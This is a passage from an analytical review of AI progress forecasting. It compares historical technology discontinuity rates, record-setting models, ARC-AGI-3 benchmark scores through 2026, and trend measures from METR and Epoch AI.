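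Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast about AI. The rate per record is probably too high, because it comes mostly from trends in which records were years or decades apart, and records that come every few weeks are usually small steps. If shipowners had timed their liners more carefully, the data would contain more small records and the same number of jumps, so the rate per record would be lower.

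The 0.1% yearly rate of discontinuities could be too low for AI, because it includes long periods when few people were working on the technology, while AI has far more researchers and money behind it. The 0.1% also depends on averaging the rates for separate trends. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, the rate was only about 0.02%, largely because some trends start with thousands of poorly documented years. A rate per researcher-year might apply better to AI, but the project did not collect the data to calculate one.

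### A sample not chosen for its jumps

In 2020, Sempere tried to avoid the bias that comes from looking for jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of them "big", which gives a base rate of 24% for big discontinuities.

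This method includes technologies without good numerical records, but the results depend heavily on one person's impressions. Sempere acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. He guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps, which would be four in 50, or 8%. The guess is plausible because AI Impacts had studied eight of his technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, but eight cases are too few to estimate the share precisely.

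Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. He counted from 1750 for older technologies and left out printing, which had jumped in the 15th century. The 11 waiting times range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, so he estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year.

That condition matters because the waiting times come only from technologies that jumped. The average leaves out the years that the other 38 went without a jump. If each of those had existed for 150 years, they would add 5,700 years to the 969 in the sample, and eleven jumps in about 6,700 years would be a rate of 0.16% a year. Sempere allowed for this by multiplying his 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, which gives 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' average, but partly by coincidence, since the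 two figures come from different thresholds, samples and starting dates.

Sempere then raised both estimates for AI, to a 30% chance that it will ever have a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance of one each year. Together they imply a chance of about 5.5% over ten years. He said that he had based the two estimates on his general experience as a forecaster, not on a principled derivation, and that more thought might change them a lot. He also noted that such estimates might apply only while humans are doing the research.

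### Disputes over the cases

Some critics think that looking for jumps in historical metrics is the wrong way to judge whether a change was sudden. They argue that a historian who searches the archives long enough can find some metric that rose smoothly through almost any upheaval. Coronavirus cases, for example, followed a smooth curve in early 2020, but most governments did not experience the pandemic as gradual. The critics would rather ask whether a change came too fast for other large groups to respond. European ships grew larger over centuries, but the Aztecs had not seen the earlier, smaller ones.

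Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. If he had mistaken some sudden changes for smooth ones, then 12 in 50 would be too low. His reply answers the charge of bias but not the critics' main point, that a smooth trend helps people prepare only if they are watching it and understand what it will lead to. An attentive observer could also have foreseen the R-7, even though it was a jump of about 500 years.

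Gradualists such as Christiano, who expect AI to advance without sharp jumps, attribute many of these cases to surges in investment. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, and governments funded radar heavily. Printing differs because very few people were trying to improve book production when the press appeared, so large gains were still available. On this view, progress depends on effort, so a surge in effort produces a surge in progress. AI already attracts a lot of money and talent, so there should be fewer easy gains left to find suddenly.

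According to one calculation from around 2020, a secret AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as AI projects that cost about $100 million. But the computing power behind leading AI systems was then growing so fast that the trend would have covered the gap in about four years, so even a jump of that size would not have counted as a moderate discontinuity.

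People also disagree about whether GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a sudden jump. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), ten times as many as the largest earlier model, which was four months old. But model sizes had grown about elevenfold in the year before, so GPT-3 was less than a year ahead of the trend. Its ability to predict text also seemed to follow the existing trend. People who expect sudden progress reply that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still jump in a more important ability, such as writing code. Older technologies could also jump on one measure without clearly jumping on another. Nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same energy.

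Some gradualists accept that about a quarter of technologies have a big jump at some point but put the chance for AI below 5%. The lower estimate is only for a jump at about the time AI reaches human-level intelligence, while the higher one includes jumps at any point in a technology's history. They also argue that physicists could have predicted the jump from nuclear fission, because it released a kind of energy that chemical explosives could not, and that nobody can name anything comparable in AI. As they understand Yudkowsky, he thinks general intelligence itself is comparable, because it is a different kind of thing from what current neural networks do. If he is right, the relevant precedents are the few cases in which a new physical effect replaced the old one, and the frequency of jumps across all technologies is a poor guide.

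## Records on AI benchmarks and in other contests

AI Impacts' historical trends include very little about AI and rarely cover failed attempts. Benchmarks and contests help with both problems. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing AI systems, and public leaderboards often list results that fell short as well as the best ones. In these data, every new record counts as a breakthrough, however small the margin.

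### Three patterns in nine domains

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, gathered 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. Every solution has a score, so they could put the attempts on each task in order and mark the records.

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
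| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data-science contests on Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data-science contests on TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Programming contests on hard optimisation problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 speeds, by circuit | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments with volunteers | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

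Yin and Wang found the same three patterns in every case they studied. The first is that the number of attempts between records is heavy-tailed, so most attempts fall in a few long periods without a record. They estimate that the exponent of the density curve is between 2 and 3, which means a tail exponent between 1 and 2. A wait ten times as long is therefore 10 to 100 times as rare.

The number of records also grows faster than it would in independent search, but more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance of setting one. In independent search, the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being a record, so the number of records grows like ln n. With a constant chance, it would grow in proportion to n.

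Finally, the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the next one tends to take. In independent search, as in a Poisson process, the time since the last record does not help predict when the next will come, and the variance in the number of records cannot exceed the mean. In these data, the variance grows roughly with the square of the mean. The lists of basic innovations are also overdispersed, but they contain far less data.

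The AI evidence is thin. AI benchmarks contribute 0.15% of the attempts, while Kaggle contributes 85%. AI tasks average 27 attempts each, and independent search would produce about four records in that many attempts, so it is hard to distinguish between laws of growth using these tasks alone. The AI results come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Researchers have less reason to publish a system that falls short, so the data probably miss many failed attempts.

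### Radical and incremental attempts

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model that has two kinds of attempt, radical and incremental. A solution consists of a very large number of components, each with a quality drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those qualities. Radical attempts redraw every component. Incremental attempts start from the best solution so far and redraw one component at a time, moving to the next once it improves. Yin and Wang call this the p model, after its only adjustable number, p, the share of attempts that are radical.

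Most records in the model come from incremental attempts. When work on a component starts, its current version is a single draw, so the first redraw has a 1/2 chance of beating it. The chance falls with each failure, as in independent search, and the first q redraws all fail with probability 1/(q + 1). After a success, the search moves to a component that nobody has worked on and the chance returns to 1/2, which never happens in independent search.

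The growth law follows from the average wait between records, which equals the sum of the chances that the wait exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on attempts. This sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no finite total, but no wait within a series of n attempts can be longer than n, so the sum effectively stops after n terms, at about ln n. A series of n attempts therefore contains about n/ln n records, which is about 22 in 100 attempts and 1,090 in 10,000, compared with 5.2 and 9.8 for independent search.

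The other two patterns come from the chance of a long wait. Suppose a task has had n attempts, Q of them since the last record. The next w attempts bring no record if both the radical and the incremental ones fail. By the ranking argument for independent search, this has probability

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w),

where the first factor is for radical attempts and the second for incremental ones. The share of radical attempts cancels out of both. While w is small compared with n, the first factor is close to 1 and the probability falls like 1/w, a tail exponent of 1. For much longer waits, both factors fall and the exponent approaches 2.

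The formula also implies that the longer a stall has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. After Q attempts without a record, if Q is much smaller than n, the chance of no record in the next Q attempts is about one half. The median further wait is therefore about ten attempts after a stall of ten, and about a hundred after a stall of a hundred. A long stall means that the current component has already had many tries, so its best version is hard to beat.

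Early luck also takes a long time to average out. In the model, the standard deviation of the number of records after n attempts is the mean divided by the square root of ln n. That is 38% of the mean after 1,000 attempts and still 27% after a million. A Poisson process with the same expected number of records after 1,000 attempts would have a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean.

Yin and Wang say that, to leading order, these results don't depend on the mix of radical and incremental attempts. This is true of long series, but the mix can matter in short ones. Their formula for the number of records after n attempts is the incremental share times n/ln n, plus the radical share times ln n. If only 10% of attempts are incremental, the formula gives 0.8 + 3.0 = 3.8 records after 27 attempts, almost the same as independent search. A benchmark of typical length could therefore show little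 sign of the model's main effect even if the model is right.

The model also assumes that radical solutions differ from each other by more than all the accumulated incremental gains. This seems doubtful in a mature field. Korzekwa observes that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, which suggests that a new design often performs worse than a refined old one for years.

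### Open and closed contests

The p model was built to reproduce three patterns, so it needs to be tested on something else. It implies that records should come faster in open contests, where everyone can see the best solution and more people can refine it. Yin and Wang tested this on the 19 programming contests. The early ones made every entry public from the start, while later ones hid all entries for the first two days. Open phases had about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval. The result held both between contests and within the later ones.

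The comparison within contests is the more convincing of the two because the open phase came second, when records should normally have become rarer. But counting records ignores their size. Once entries are public, anyone can change one line of the leading program and set a record by a tiny margin, so 2.3 times as many records could mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress.

In a second test, on contests that keep entries private, the current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n. Yin and Wang apply this to AI companies. A company that keeps its best model private can refine it, while its rivals have to beat a model they can't examine. This could give one developer a growing lead without any large jump. However, record holders may be the strongest teams, and would then set more records even if access to the best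 solution made no difference.

### Attempts, years and unequal tasks

The model measures exposure in attempts, so it gives no dates by itself. One field may take a month to make 100 more attempts, while another may take ten years. If attempts come at a steady rate, the average gap between records grows only like ln n, where n is the number of attempts, so it doubles between 100 and 10,000 attempts. This fits the constant or slowly lengthening gaps that Erdil and Sevilla found on AI benchmarks.

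A bigger problem is that the memory might come from combining tasks of different difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 1/5 chance of setting a record on one task and a 1/100 chance on another, regardless of earlier attempts. If we pick an attempt that is equally likely to come from either task and see that it set a record, there is a 95% chance that it came from the easy task, and the expected wait for the next record is about 10 attempts. If there has been no record in the last 20 attempts, the task is almost certainly the hard one, and the expected wait is about 99. The time since the last record therefore predicts the next wait well, even though neither task has any memory.

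The same mixture would make the number of records vary widely between tasks. Yin and Wang divide the waits by their averages before comparing domains, but this need not remove differences between tasks in the same domain. Their main text has no test that separates memory from unequal difficulty. Unequal difficulty alone can't explain all three patterns, because if each task's chance of a record stayed constant, the number of records would grow in proportion to n, which doesn't match the data. But tasks whose chances decline at different speeds might produce all three.

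The same difficulty arises in telling contagion from a varying rate in the lists of basic innovations, but here the data exist to resolve it. With more than 6,000 separate task histories, a researcher could check whether long stalls predict long waits within a single task, comparing points with similar numbers of attempts. The answer hardly matters to someone forecasting an unfamiliar benchmark, because a long stall is a reason to expect a longer wait under either explanation. It does matter for the claim that one advance sets off others, which only the p model supports.

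### How large the improvements are

Yin and Wang say little about the size of records. Erdil and Sevilla studied the size of improvements earlier, using 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. Both studies use AI data from Papers with Code, so they are not independent evidence about AI.

All the benchmarks had scores between 0% and 100%, which Erdil and Sevilla expressed as error rates and converted to log-odds. If the error rate is R, its odds are R/(1 − R), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. An error rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, one of 10% has −2.2 and one of 1% has −4.6. If L_t is the log-odds of the error at the tth record, their formula is

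ln(L_t − L_(t+1)) = α + β ln *t* + ε,

where ε is a normally distributed random error. In other words, the size of each improvement is a constant times *t* to the power β, multiplied by a random factor. Each benchmark has its own α, drawn from a distribution shared by all of them. This helps because even the longest series had only 13 improvements.

The average α was −1.55 and the average β was −0.57, so the median first improvement is 0.21 in log-odds and the tenth is 0.06. On a benchmark with a 20% error rate, the first would cut the rate to 16.8% and the tenth only to 19.1%. Improvements get smaller, but their sum has no limit because β is above −1. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from any floor. In their speedrunning data, β was about −0.93, close to −1, below which total progress would have a limit.

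To test the formula, they left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the earlier ones. The error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. This is a useful gain, but over a weak baseline, since every result they left out was an improvement and a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong. The test did not cover the timing of the next record. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the exact form of the decline remains uncertain.

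The random factor is large, with a standard deviation of about one on the log scale, so 95% of improvements fall in a range whose top is about 54 times its bottom. About 2% of improvements should be more than two standard deviations above the median, or more than about 7.4 times the usual size, and about 2% of the formula's actual errors were that large. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that about one improvement in 50 is ten times the usual size, though their fitted spread gives closer to one in 60 for a factor of exactly ten.

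They did not model trend breaks. They saw a few in the speedrunning data, but too few to test a model, and no series clearly had two. This omission matters for AI because a formula without trend breaks treats the first fast step as a lucky draw and predicts that the next will be smaller again, although the faster pace may last.

### How bounded scores create jumps

Erdil and Sevilla used log-odds because a percentage score can't rise above 100% or fall below zero. If a system gains the same amount of log-odds every month, its score follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A gain of 1 in log-odds lifts a score from 1% to 2.7%, from 38% to 62%, or from 97.3% to 99%. On a graph of percentages, the middle gain looks like a breakthrough.

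The middle of a benchmark's score curve is steeper when the designers choose questions of similar difficulty, because once systems can barely solve one, they can soon solve nearly all of them. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, systems solve them a few at a time and the score rises gradually.

Records also stall when scores get close to a test's maximum. On ARC-AGI-1, an older test of visual puzzles, ARC Prize's *Results* shows a top score of 98.5% on 9 June 2026. By late November, several models had matched that score but none had beaten it. In data like Yin and Wang's, this would look like a long wait for the next record, even if the models were improving quickly at other tasks.

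### ARC-AGI-3, March to November 2026

The newest test in the same series is a good check on all this because models' scores rose from near zero to a high level within eight months. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 135 small games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win, usually over several levels. Official scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, does not publish.

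The score makes progress look steeper than it is. For each level, the evaluators divide the number of actions a typical good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. They stop an AI that uses more than five times as many actions as the human median. If a model took ten times as many actions as the human on every level, and each new version halved that number, the scores would be 0%, 4%, 16% and 64%.

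Later levels also count for more, and a player can reach them only by finishing the earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. If a model had a 10% chance of passing each level as efficiently as a person, its expected score would be 0.8%. At chances of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, its expected score would be 4%, 12%, 30% and 69%, so steady progress on individual levels would look like a sudden jump in the total.

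The scores below are from the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one move to the next. The first and third are from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the second is from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The fourth and fifth are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports the last in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

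| Date in 2026 | Record holder | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds of the score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best at launch | 0.51% | | −5.27 | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | −4.18 | 1.09 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 6.3 | −2.47 | 1.71 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 22.4 | −0.84 | 1.63 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.52 | 1.36 |
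| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 16.3 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November but did not set a record on this setup, scoring 70.3% according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

The rise came in several large steps. Each record multiplied the odds by two to six, and the largest step made up 26% of the total gain in log-odds. In percentage points, the step to GPT-6 Astra looks dominant, at 41% of the total gain. The last step may have been two, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in late September. ARC Prize's list shows each model's best run on any setup and does not include the setup used for this score.

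AI Impacts' measure of a jump depends heavily on the choice of scale. Between March and 9 July, the record rose by 0.07 points a day. Claude Opus 5 then raised it by 22.4 points in 15 days, which put it about ten months ahead of the trend. Measured in log-odds, the same gain was only about seven weeks ahead. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, but no result on a four-month-old benchmark could have reached it.

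Log-odds also distort differences near the ends of the scale. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives the best launch score as 0.37%, which would increase the first step from 1.09 to 1.41. The difference may come from a change in scoring. In April, ARC Prize began comparing models with the median human player instead of the second-best. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this and a looser cap on each level raised scores by about half a percentage point. Adding that to a score of 0.3% raises its log-odds by 1.0, as much as a new record, without any change in the models. Scores this low also don't reliably rank the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both released in the spring.

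### The same models on a different setup

The record depends heavily on the software that connects a model to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Tripling a score of 7.78% would add 1.3 in log-odds, most of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

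François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but that software custom-made for the benchmark was not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since also reported results from an adapted setup that keeps a model's reasoning between moves. At the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

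TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different setups. The gap between them is 9.4 in log-odds, more than the whole rise on the standard setup from March to November. A graph of both scores would show a jump of that size in two months, a large part of which came from the change of setup.

Models had some of the ability before September. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that has a model describe each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. In July they reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games with this software, up from 13.33% without it. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize does not accept such scores as official,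 because designers who have seen the games can build their own insight into the software. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one public game with custom software but stayed at 0.0% on another.

These results resemble the missing links in Silverberg and Verspagen's grid, where a small addition makes a large stock of unused knowledge usable. The quick rise in official scores on the adapted setup would have surprised a forecaster who followed only those scores, but knowing about the July experiments would have given some warning.

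Scores with the adapted setup also reached the maximum. None of the next 12 models with a listed score beat GPT-6 Astra's run, which ARC Prize lists as 99.95%. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 100% in November, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted setup. Even a more capable model cannot set another record on that version of the test.

### Larger steps than the 2021 data predict

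Erdil and Sevilla's formula gives median improvements of 0.21, 0.14, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.08 in log-odds for the first five records on a typical benchmark. The five improvements on ARC-AGI-3 were 5 to 14 times as large. Three of them were more than ten times the median, which under the formula should happen about once in 60 improvements. All five were large, whereas the formula would lead a forecaster to expect the record to come from one outlier in an otherwise ordinary series.

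There are at least three possible explanations, and five steps are too few to choose between them. The benchmark results in the 2021 data came from many research papers, each of which might add a fraction of a point. ARC Prize mostly tests finished models from large companies, and each release combines many improvements that a paper-by-paper record would have counted separately. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also picked games that people find easy and models found nearly impossible, so a general gain in ability could raise the score a lot. Finally, AI progress may have started to come in larger steps on most benchmarks since 2021. Fitting the same formula to benchmarks from 2024 to 2026, with separate results for research papers and company releases, would help show which explanation is right.

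## Long-run AI trend lines and forecasts made from them

Record scores on a single test such as ARC-AGI-3 can rise in large steps, but measures that combine many tasks have risen much more smoothly, and forecasters often extrapolate those trends. This approach relies on the main alternative to jump models, in which a technology improves at a steady exponential rate and random shocks push it somewhat above or below its expected path.

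### Steady progress with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk. If *y* is the natural logarithm of what one unit costs, the model is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

where μ is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock from a normal curve with standard deviation K. For transistors, μ was −0.50, a fall of about 39% a year, and K was 0.24.

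Shocks are permanent in this model. If a lucky year leaves the cost 20% below its expected path, the forecast stays 20% below that path and falls at the old rate. The more familiar method, fitting a straight line through the logarithms, treats every deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that their model forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead.

To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and extend the average change of the past *m* years. The variance of the error is

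K² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from the shocks that will accumulate, and the second comes from estimating the trend with only *m* years of data. The table gives the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Trend known exactly | Trend from 20 years of data | Trend from 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
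| 20 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

Good years also tend to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. If half of each shock carries over, the error of a ten-year forecast made from five years of data is about 27% larger than if none does.

They tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each up to 20 years ahead and based on the five previous yearly changes. Once they allowed for the carry-over, the errors for all the technologies roughly followed the single distribution the model predicted. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), and the model gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

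Under the model, large jumps should almost never happen. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line puts K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. At an improvement of 0.10 a year, K is 0.096, or about one year's progress. A jump of ten extra years' progress in a single year would then be more than ten standard deviations, which is practically impossible if shocks are normally distributed, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails. Yet AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of more than ten years in 38 trends.

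Much of the conflict probably comes from the data. AI Impacts looked for jumps and found them mostly in features that were not a product's main purpose. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost series they could find, which usually begin only once the product is on sale and so miss the technology's arrival. Long gaps between records can also make ordinary shocks look like discontinuities. With five years of data and a 20-year gap, such shocks alone give an error of about ten years' progress, which would pass AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

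Exposure can be measured by cumulative production instead of calendar years, as in Wright's law, under which cost falls with the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. The two methods are equivalent as long as total production grows exponentially. By the same logic, AI forecasts based on time and those based on computing power will agree until the growth of computing power changes.

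*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the exponential model to technologies whose improvement nobody had measured. Earlier work on about 30 technologies had shown that the position of a technology's patents in the citation network predicts how fast it improves. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies that cover 97% of US patents. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for client-server network software. The fastest-improving technologies are mostly software, where long performance records are rare, so the highest estimates are the hardest to check. The method also gives each technology one constant rate, so it can't show a jump or a trend break.

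### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each AI system six times per task, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time).

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an AI's fitted chance of success is one half. It measures difficulty and is a poor guide to how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. An AI's success rate can also differ greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third, never solved another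 third and sometimes solved the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated how quickly the horizon doubles. The last column of the table extrapolates one year from METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, using each new doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year later |
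|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 91 hours |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast almost fivefold. The choice of tasks also matters, because the new set made the measured trend since 2023 faster even though the models were the same. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

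A single new model is weak evidence about which trend line is right. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, one month ahead of the 89-day trend and five months ahead of the 196-day trend. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the forecasts from both trends (9.6 and 7.0 hours, respectively). In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models.

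Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always require the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people take. It found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, and a model could seem to jump across the first range after only a modest gain in ability.

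The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits a steady exponential and three other curves to METR's newer results and finds that all four match those results about equally well. Steady exponential growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average. A version that speeds up reaches it in November 2027, and one that levels off almost never does.

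By mid-2026 the models were close to the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Some forecasters now infer horizons from other benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these inferred horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's widened between June and October. METR accepts part of this criticism, since its tasks are tidier than real work and suit someone new to a project. If the gap keeps widening, growth on tidy tasks will also overstate growth in practice.

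### Epoch's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index that gives each model a single score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that old scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch refits the index.

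Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this training improved by six points a year. The best score has made few large jumps. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, six points above o1-mini, a smaller model released three months earlier. A six-point gain takes about five months at 14 points a year, so o1 was roughly two months ahead of the trend.

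A separate Epoch analysis covers all models and puts the change earlier, in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 afterwards. Epoch also reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It warns that index scores from before 2023, which help set the estimate of the earlier pace, are very uncertain.

### Telling a trend break from a large shock

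A result well above the trend line may be a measurement error, a permanent jump or the start of a faster trend. For example, if an index gains two points with each new model and stands at 106, a score of 112 for the next model is four points above the line.

| Cause | Next model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| One permanent jump | 114 | 116 | 118 |
| Faster trend, six points per model | 118 | 124 | 130 |

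In Farmer and Lafond's model, a jump is one unusually large shock, while a trend break changes the average of all later changes. When a surprising result first appears, nobody can tell which of the two it is, because a test for a break compares the average change before and after the result.

The number of later results needed to detect a speed-up depends on its size and on whether shocks last. The next table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, assuming that the old pace is known exactly and that the typical shock equals one ordinary step.

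| New pace compared with old | Shocks are permanent | Deviations are temporary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 50 | 8 |
| 1.9 times | 10 | 4 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2 |

These figures are minimums. The middle column doubles if the old pace is estimated from no more results than the new one. Analysts also usually choose the date of the break after seeing the data, the same problem as with clusters of basic innovations. Allowing for this requires a difference of about three standard errors instead of two, which nearly doubles the middle column again. Leading models appear only every few months, so a 40% acceleration could take years to confirm.

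Epoch's own tests have this weakness. They showed an acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, but a single straight line best described the fourth, which is based on the WeirdML benchmark. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, but adds that it had only about a year of earlier data. Epoch's method also tests for only one breakpoint, although a real acceleration might be gradual.

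*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tested an automated detector of accelerating growth on artificial data only. With a lot of noise, the detector caught 85% of the accelerating series and falsely flagged 15% of the others. At those rates, if one real series in ten were accelerating, only about 39% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The detector tests for a positive third derivative, which ordinary exponential growth also has.

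The most recent claim of a break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR found that progress on AECI, a capabilities index for Anthropic's models, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's interval for the wider speed-up in capabilities as about 1.3 to 3 times.

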